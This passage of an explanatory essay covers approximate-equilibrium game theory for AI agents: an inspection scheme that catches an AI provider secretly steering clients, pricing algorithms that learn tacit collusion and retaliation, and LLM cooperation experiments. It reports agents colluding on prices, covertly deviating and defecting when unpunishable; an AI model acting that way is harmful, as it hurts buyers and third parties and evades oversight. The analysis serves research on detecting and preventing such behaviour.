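A test move works because it uses all the influence the inspected provider has. Suppose the provider that advises most drivers is under inspection, while the burglars' main provider secretly has 1% of burglars name the planner. The inspected provider advises 10% of burglars, so it could have caused this. But eventually it makes a test move, having all its burglars name the planner, and 11% of burglars do so in that round. It could not have produced more than 10% alone, so the others clear it. The deviator cannot avoid deviating during a test, because it does not know when the tests will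 come.

Once the deviator is under inspection, every other agent is following the schedule, so no action can occur more often than the deviator could have caused. The others therefore never clear the deviator, and they punish it after every block in which it deviates too often.

Before its own turn as suspect, a deviator may get an innocent provider punished if none of its deviations in a block coincides with a revealing test. But whenever it deviates often in a block, that block has at least a fixed chance of clearing the suspect. The deviator can therefore do this only for a limited time on average, and its gain becomes negligible as δ approaches 1.

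If everyone is honest, nobody is cleared, and the first provider stays under inspection forever. If the test moves reduce that provider's payoff, it gains by skipping them, and the rules in the proof do not punish it for testing too little. The tolerance has to be at least as large as this gain.

### From the tolerance to the length of punishment

A smaller tolerance makes punishment longer in three steps. Let Δ be the largest difference that instructions can make to a provider's payoff in one round. A provider under inspection can deviate in a share 3p of the rounds without being punished, which may gain it 3pΔ per round. The proof limits this to a twelfth of the tolerance, so

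p ≤ ε/(36Δ)

The rest of the tolerance covers rounding, what a deviator gains while others are under inspection, and the gap between the target and what an honest provider gets.

Rarer tests then require longer blocks. An honest provider will sometimes make unusually many tests by chance, and the others must not mistake this for cheating. Shaki and colleagues use a bound of e^(−2p²T) on the probability that it makes more than twice the expected number. To make the resulting errors small enough, they need

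T ≥ ln[24U(2 + c)/ε] / (2p²)

where U is the largest payoff in absolute size and c is the length of the punishment relative to the block.

Longer blocks in turn require longer punishments, because a deviator may enjoy its best payoff in every round of a block before the others respond. If b is that best payoff, v the target and w the minmax payoff, the average over the block and the punishment must not exceed v:

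(Tb + Kw)/(T + K) ≤ v, or K/T ≥ (b − v)/(v − w)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so the punishment lasts as long as the block. In the heist, a provider can average at most 1, its target is 0, and the others can hold it to −1.01, so a punishment as long as the block is again enough. If the ratio differs between providers, the proof uses the largest one.

The table applies these formulas to payoffs between 0 and 5, with a target of 3 and a minmax payoff of 1. It assumes γ is at least half of ε, because a smaller γ would require even rarer tests.

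| Tolerance ε | Frequency of tests | Rounds per block | Rounds of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 round in 180 | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 round in 1,800 | 13 million | 13 million |
| 0.01 | 1 round in 18,000 | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion |

Under perfect monitoring, with the same three payoffs, one or two rounds of punishment were enough for patient players at ε = 0.1. The ratio of punishment length to block length does not depend on ε, but dividing ε by ten makes both more than a hundred times longer.

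The block is this long partly because the bound is loose. Tests are rare, and for rare events a standard Chernoff bound limits the same probability to e^(−pT/3). With that bound, the block for ε = 0.1 could be about 44,000 rounds, and its length would grow roughly in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

Shorter blocks would still not make the theorem much more practical, because they also leave fewer chances for a test to coincide with a deviation. With three providers, two actions per role and ε = 0.1, the proof needs games to last about 73 billion rounds on average, so that what a deviator gains before its own inspection is negligible. At one round per second, that is about 2,300 years. Shorter blocks would reduce the length only to about 30 billion rounds. Shaki and colleagues aim to show that suitable strategies exist, not to find the fastest ones.

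False alarms do little harm by comparison. At ε = 0.1, the bound allows at most one wrongful punishment in 3,600 blocks, and the punishment is temporary, unlike in test-then-punish.

### Exact equilibria for fewer targets

Game theorists knew about the attribution problem long before it was applied to AI. *General properties of long-run supergames* (Renault and Tomala, 2011) lists five obstacles to extending the folk theorem to imperfect monitoring, one of which is that all players may detect a deviation without knowing who deviated.

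Earlier theorems obtain a stricter equilibrium by excluding some games or targets. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax level in an exact equilibrium that holds after every history. Its central condition is that deviations by any two players must affect the public outcome differently. The providers in the heist do not meet this condition, because if 1% of burglars name the planner, the outcome looks the same whichever provider instructed them.

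*Repeated games with public deterministic monitoring* (Laclau and Tomala, 2017) gives the closest exact result. The result applies to players who do not randomise and who see a public signal that only partly reveals their actions. As they become more patient, these players can sustain a target in an exact perfect equilibrium if it meets two conditions. First, some way of producing the target must leave no player with a deviation that is both profitable and undetectable. Second, for every way of weighting the players, the weighted average of their payoffs must be at least the minmax level of that average. Putting all the weight on one player gives the usual minmax condition, so the other weightings can only rule out further targets. Shaki and colleagues do not need this restriction, but they rely on secret randomisation and obtain only an approximate equilibrium.

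When monitoring is imperfect, requiring an exact equilibrium can rule out the efficient outcome, even for very patient players. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a partnership in which every exact equilibrium falls short of the efficient outcome by at least a fixed amount, however little the partners discount the future. The shortfall disappears only if they do not discount at all.

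Even when players see everything, a tolerance can greatly enlarge the set of targets. Renault and Tomala describe a game in which players 1 and 2 compete for one unit per round, and player 3 has no choices but gets 1 when the others choose one particular combination of actions. In every exact equilibrium with discounting, players 1 and 2 must randomise evenly, so player 3 averages 1/4. With a tolerance, they can take turns at winning and use that combination every second round, which gives player 3 an average of 1/2. Players 1 and 2 then each average 1/2, which is their minmax payoff, so no punishment can take back what one of them gains by winning out of turn. But that gain is at most 1, so if the players are patient enough, its effect on their average payoff falls within any given tolerance.

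*An Approximate Folk Theorem with Imperfect Private Information* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) had already used ε-equilibrium to get around imperfect monitoring, with a tolerance that shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1. Its theorem requires the game to be "informationally connected" and covers only targets that meet a condition of mutual punishability. Shaki and colleagues instead fix the tolerance first and then require the players to be patient enough, so a smaller tolerance needs new strategies with longer blocks.

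### Obedient clients and known shares

The proof assumes that clients always follow their provider's instructions. Shaki and colleagues defend this as an approximation. They cite evidence that people often follow AI advice even against their own judgement, and they note that many clients may be simple software agents. But clients can have a strong reason to disobey. A burglar who names the planner gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0, and no punishment targets individual clients.

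Even a little disobedience would defeat the punishment constructed in the proof. Suppose 1% of all burglars name the planner whatever their provider tells them. A deviating provider under inspection could then have all its burglars name the planner for one round. The total, including the disobedient clients of other providers, would exceed the number that the inspected provider could have produced alone, so the other providers would clear it. The providers could allow for disobedience in their thresholds only if they knew how common it was.

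Errors about client shares cause the same problem. If the others believe a provider advises 10% of burglars and it actually advises 12%, its own test moves will clear it. Shaki and colleagues say the theorem can be extended to uncertain and changing shares, as long as all providers know the probabilities. Their analysis does not allow clients to switch providers, although clients might well leave one that was being punished.

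The construction also relies on an unstated condition that every provider has clients in at least two roles. A provider learns how clients in a role behave by watching the ones its own clients meet. If it advises only planners, it never sees a planner who follows a rival's advice, so it cannot carry out the checks for that role.

Finally, the providers must act as patient, rational players that maximise their clients' total payoff. Shaki and colleagues present this as a possible future, because developers now typically optimise language models to give useful answers to individual users. A model that served each burglar individually would recommend naming the planner.

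## What pricing algorithms and language-model agents do when defection pays

When defecting pays a little, cooperation lasts only if the agents don't take that gain. They may never find it, or they may find it and still prefer to cooperate. In other cases, agents cooperate because cooperating already pays best. These cases can't be distinguished by measuring only how often agents cooperate.

### Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

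The best-known evidence comes from algorithms that set prices. Calvano and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms compete repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, and then prices gradually recovered.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, ran the same kind of market with two firms and 15 possible prices. The firms settled at average prices of 1.81 and 1.82, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. On average they earned 88% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make.

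With the demand function that Calvano and colleagues used and a unit cost of 1, each firm earns about 0.33 per round when both charge 1.82. A firm that cut its price to 1.62 could earn 0.37 for one round, a gain of 13%. It would then earn only 0.22 in a round at the competitive price, losing more than twice what it had gained, so even a short price war is enough to deter a price cut.

Algorithms may charge high prices because they haven't learned that undercutting pays, so high prices alone don't show that they have reached an equilibrium. Sivachandran and Paleja assume that the learned strategies form a "simple penal code", Abreu's arrangement with one fixed punishment for each player. They base this assumption on the retaliation that Calvano and colleagues observed. They also cite Bertrand and colleagues (2025), who show that Q-learners playing against themselves can learn to collude in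 the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The folk theorem shows that such outcomes can be equilibria, but it doesn't show that a learning algorithm will reach them.

Their own method, CURB, tries to stop collusion by making retaliation costly. An algorithm that retaliates must act differently after its rival defects than after it cooperates. CURB measures how far the two sets of action probabilities differ, using the total variation distance. It multiplies this distance by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the algorithm's reward during training. For two players, Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a punishment strong enough to sustain collusion must produce a distance of at least

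(1 − δ) × L / R

where L is the discounted loss that the punishment causes the deviator and R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in a round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, a punishment that just cancels the gain of 2 gives a lower limit of 0.1 × 2/5 = 0.04. With a total tolerance of 1, the punishment has to cost only 1, and the limit falls to 0.02. Cartel members that tolerate small gains could therefore retaliate less visibly.

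The full method cut the collusion index from 0.88 to 0.003 at λ = 0.2, bringing prices down almost to the competitive level. The penalty on retaliation achieved only part of this by itself. Two algorithms that ignore each other can still both settle on a high price, even though each would profit by cutting it. CURB's second component therefore adds invented experiences to the training data, in which a firm cuts its price and nobody retaliates. These had little effect without the penalty, presumably because real retaliation kept contradicting them. The success of the combination implies that if the algorithms had been passing up a profitable price cut, they did so because they had not learned it was profitable.

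This is a good result in a market, because cooperation between sellers can harm buyers. Sivachandran and Paleja count an outcome as collusive only if it leaves a third party worse off than competition would. They mention the US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which alleged that its pricing software helped landlords coordinate rent increases. The definition of ε-enforceability considers only the players' incentives, so a stable cartel meets it as easily as a stable agreement to share a resource.

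### Language models that pass up large gains

Language models have learned from human text as well as from rewards, so they may cooperate for reasons unrelated to punishment. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying how much a player gains by not cooperating. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses it all with probability p.

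The fair share is 20 units per player. Suppose five of the six players each contribute 20 whatever the sixth does. If the sixth also contributes 20, it keeps 20. If it contributes nothing, the group misses its target and the sixth keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so the deviation gain is 20 − 40p.

| Risk of losing everything (p) | Payoff from the fair share | Payoff from contributing nothing | Deviation gain |
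|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4 | −16 |

The researchers tested one model from each of five companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five contributed about the fair share at every positive level of risk. Four models also contributed when there was no risk, even though contributing could only cost them money. The models mostly behaved the same way whatever the gain from defecting, whereas an agent with a small tolerance would pass up small gains and take large ones.

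In separate questions that did not affect the game, the researchers asked the models whether a player would earn more on average by contributing the fair share and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. Several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but kept contributing about the same amount even when contributing nothing would have paid more. They may not have considered this comparison while playing, so the result does not prove that they deliberately gave up money.

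The prompt's wording also encouraged the models to contribute. It stated that the group "must" reach the target, contained two hints at an equal split and did not specify the players' own goal. When a different prompt stated that only the player's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the fair share at high risk.

Another way to look for a tolerance is to scale all payoffs together. Agents that ignore gains below a fixed amount should cooperate less as the stakes grow, while agents that ignore gains below a fixed share of the stakes should cooperate at the same rate. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. They multiplied the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, so the gain from defecting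 against a cooperator ranged from 0.02 to 2,000 points.

The results fit neither kind of tolerance. Grok 4.20 mostly defected at tiny stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, with cooperation rates ranging from 27% to 91%. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative as the stakes rose, while Qwen3 became slightly less so. At every scale, Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when the prompt told them they were selfish than when it told them they were cooperative. A cooperation rate measured at one scale with one prompt is therefore poor evidence of how agents like these would respond to a particular gain from defecting.

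*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) varies the relative payoffs. The language models learn how similar their opponent is to them, which matters because a similar opponent will probably make the same choice. In the paper's formal model, a player with standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs is indifferent between cooperating and defecting at a similarity of 50%. This threshold falls to 20% if mutual cooperation is worth 5, and to 10% if it is worth 10. The language models' behaviour followed these predictions quite well.

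The same experiments varied how much Gemini models reasoned before choosing. As similarity increased, models that reasoned little moved gradually from defecting to cooperating, while those that reasoned a lot switched abruptly. Near the threshold, an agent that switches gradually sometimes cooperates when defecting would give it a slightly higher payoff, and sometimes defects when cooperating would. More reasoning reduces both errors, so a designer cannot count on agents continuing to cooperate when defecting is slightly better.

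### Retaliation, forgiveness and the last round

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports how agents responded when a partner defected. Two Gemini Pro agents each chose how much to produce, and each earned its own output multiplied by (15 minus the total output). In the single-round equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25, but each would earn 28.1 if both produced 3.75. Both agents began at 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75.

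In round 6, the researchers made one firm produce 5.625, the most profitable one-round deviation, which raised its profit by 3.5. The other agent retaliated by raising its output to 5. When the researchers then made the defector cut its output to 2.5, the other agent returned to its cooperative output of 3.75.

This retaliation is close to the minimum needed to deter defection. A defector's best response to an output of 5 earns it 25, 3.1 less than under cooperation. If the agent forgave it after one such round, the defector would still earn 0.4 more in total than by cooperating. The threat fully deters defection only if the agent retaliates for longer or until the defector makes an apology that lowers its own earnings, as in the experiment.

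The agents were less restrained near the end. In round 9, one raised its output to 4.5, capturing about two thirds of the available gain. In the final round, an agent played its exact best response. Defecting in the last round gains at most 3.5, or 1.25% of what a firm earns from ten rounds of cooperation. Radner's firms could cooperate to the end with a tolerance of that size, but the Gemini agents reasoned that no punishment could follow and defected.

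Yao and colleagues also varied the temptation by making the product worth more to one agent than to the other. When the difference was small, the agents kept their outputs similar even though they could have earned more. When it was large, they suddenly switched to selfish play. The researchers model this as a limit on how much profit an agent will give up to match its partner. If the partner produces 3.75, an agent with a valuation of 15 gives up 3.5 per round by matching it, and an agent with a valuation of 20 gives up 19.1.

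This limit resembles a tolerance but seems to come from concern for fairness. In their written reasoning, the agents considered the other player's payoff as well as their own. An agent that values fairness may not regard the extra money as a gain. The agents' restraint also depends on the setting. When groups of agents could see only the total output, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome. In the study's other game, agents bid for a shared resource, and the prompt itself advised them to bid low, match cooperative partners and punish exploitation.

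### Making cooperation the best choice

If designers can change the incentives, they don't need to rely on agents' restraint. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of doing this in *CoopEval*. They told six language models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Without any of the four mechanisms, the recent models nearly always defected.

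The four mechanisms work as follows:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and they see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see the new partner's record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them. It might cooperate if both delegate and defect if only one does, so a player who refuses to delegate gets 1 instead of 2.
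- **Contracts:** players agree in advance on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms themselves and then voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can make cooperation an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue. For reputation, the proof uses the version with the longer records. In practice, the results differed widely. The table shows the average payoff on a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates.

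| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. In two of the games, most models defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round, before anyone had a record. The models retaliated, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected, but they did little to reward a good reputation. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

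The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. Without a mechanism, this switching drives out the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it strengthens cooperation by driving out models that defect when cooperating would earn them more.

However, these results do not show that selfish agents forgo small gains from defecting. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent punishment makes cooperation exactly enforceable once the probability of another round reaches 0.5. The models cooperated about equally at probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Theory allows this because defecting against a partner who punishes permanently does not pay at any of the three. A test at 0.45 would have left a small gain from defecting.

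Population structure also affects what selection favours. In the game that Huynh and colleagues studied, players in the same group face the same risk, so whoever contributes less earns more unless everyone is certain to lose everything. In a population of six that played as a single group, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. In a simulated population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high. In that larger population, a model's success depends on its average payoff across many groups, including those that fail.

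### When reasoning agents approach equilibrium

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives conditions under which agents eventually stop passing up available gains. An agent starts with a finite list of strategies that its opponent might be using, and the true one must be on the list. After each round, the agent updates the probability of each strategy, picks one at random according to these probabilities, and plays a best response to it.

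While the agent is still uncertain, it loses some payoff by picking a single strategy instead of averaging over all of them. Kang shows that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this loss is at most the probability that two independent picks would differ. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 90% and another 10%, the bound is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02.

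The theorem requires that the agent's uncertainty eventually disappears, except between strategies that make no difference to its best response. It also excludes a class of games in which learning and optimising can conflict. Under these conditions, for every ε above 0, play is from some point on always within ε of some ε-equilibrium of the rest of the game. ε limits both the gain from deviating, measured in average discounted payoff, and the difference between the two predicted courses of play, measured with less weight on later rounds. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

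The result holds for every positive ε, so it also limits cooperation that depends on a fixed tolerance. If a steady pattern of cooperation is stable only when agents ignore a gain of 0.1 per round, agents that meet Kang's conditions cannot keep it up for ever, because their play must eventually approach equilibria with much smaller tolerances. Exactly enforceable cooperation and mutual defection can both last, and the theorem does not determine which the agents will reach.

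Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B in five games. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with a probability of 0.75 after every round. With permanent punishment, cooperation is exactly enforceable from a continuation probability of 0.25 in a game between a seller who chooses quality and a buyer, 0.4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 0.5 in a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk. All three thresholds are below 0.75, so these games test whether agents can find and follow a cooperative equilibrium, not whether they ignore a gain from defecting.

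All the agents were given a description of one cooperative strategy and told to expect it from their opponent. Near the end of the guaranteed rounds, the model never followed the cooperative path when it answered directly or predicted only the opponent's next move. It followed the path at least 99.5% of the time when it guessed the opponent's whole strategy and a program simulated the consequences of each reply. That rate fell to between 73% and 79% when the agents also had to learn their payoffs from noisy results. Looking further ahead made these agents more cooperative, but the program did much of the planning for them.

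### Cooperating, having little to gain, and refusing a gain

The language-model experiments all record cooperation. They differ in whether they establish how much an agent could gain by defecting, and whether it knew.

| Study | Gain from defecting | Evidence that agents knew | Did the temptation vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and colleagues | Calculated exactly against fixed partners | Answers to separate questions | Yes, with the risk |
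| Yao and colleagues | Follows from the profit formula | Written reasoning | Yes, with the valuation gap |
| *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* | Formal model gives the point of indifference | Choices shift with the incentives | Yes, with payoffs and similarity |
| Han and colleagues | Known for a single round | None | Only the scale of all payoffs |
| Tewolde and colleagues | None in the cooperative equilibria | Written reasoning | Not enough to make defection pay under repetition |
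| Kang | None in the cooperative equilibria | A program calculates it | No |

A tolerance relies on an agent noticing a small gain and not taking it, which is the behaviour that studies have found least often. Huynh and colleagues came closest, but they asked their questions about payoffs only at risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, where the gain from contributing nothing is 16, 0 and −16 units respectively. At a risk of 0.45 the gain would be 2 units, and the same questions would show whether a model that recognises a small gain takes it.

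Tewolde and colleagues saw an agent pass up a gain it had recognised. GPT-4o, an older model, sometimes worked out that one action was better whatever the others did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". This was a mistake in reasoning. In the simulations without a mechanism, selection for payoff removed the more cooperative models.

### Do stronger optimisers make every tolerance unsafe?

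One argument against tolerating even small gains from defection is that an arrangement is protected only while those gains are hard to find. A program needs to find a profitable deviation only once and can then use it in every round with every partner. A gain of 0.1 per round adds up to 100,000 over a thousand rounds with each of a thousand partners. As searching takes less effort, smaller gains become worth finding.

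A capable optimiser could also do serious damage for a negligible gain, like the repeat offender in the earlier example, which gained 0.105 per round while its partner lost more than 2.5.

Some of the evidence supports this worry. Gemini agents took a last-round gain worth about 1% of their total profit, and more reasoning made Gemini models switch more sharply between cooperating and defecting. The contributions that Huynh and colleagues observed are evidence against it, but their models were chosen because they could plausibly be used to run many agents, and the prompt favoured contributing. None of these experiments used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, or trained an agent specifically to exploit the others.

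Tewolde and colleagues found that pressure to earn more increased cooperation. This is a good argument for strong optimisers when cooperation is exactly enforceable. It does not apply when cooperation is enforceable only within a tolerance, because defecting can then still pay a little, and the same pressure favours agents that defect.

A contract can close that gap. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a lone defector must pay its partner 2. The defector then gets 3, the same as by cooperating, and the partner gets 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other player does. A much smaller payment is enough if the players also punish each defection with one round of mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, a player who defects and is punished this way still gains 0.2, so a payment of 0.2 per offence removes the gain from defecting once or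 repeatedly.

Payments can also replace the statistical tests that Capitaine and colleagues use. In the earlier example, where player 2 may defect in 20% of rounds, it could pay 2 each time it defects and receive a fixed 0.4 per round. If it keeps to 20%, the payments cancel out on average. If it defects more often, it pays back the 2 it gains from each extra defection, so nobody needs to decide whether its record is suspicious. These payments come from the players themselves, unlike those that steer low-regret learners towards cooperation.

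The language models wrote such contracts fairly well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did, and in the public goods game 94% did. They had more trouble in a trust game, where most models succeeded 50% to 67% of the time. When the six models were equally common, contracts produced the highest average payoff of the four mechanisms.

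The software in these experiments enforced every contract automatically, but elsewhere someone has to verify what each agent did and collect the payment. If several AI providers could have caused a deviation, as in the heist example, nobody knows whom to charge. Tewolde and colleagues also note that players cannot always transfer value to one another, and that one-sided promises of payment are not enough to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players have to accept the contract before it takes effect.

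Contracts that work can also stabilise harmful cooperation, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. Two sellers whose price war is slightly too short to deter undercutting could make their cartel exactly stable by agreeing on a small penalty for each price cut.
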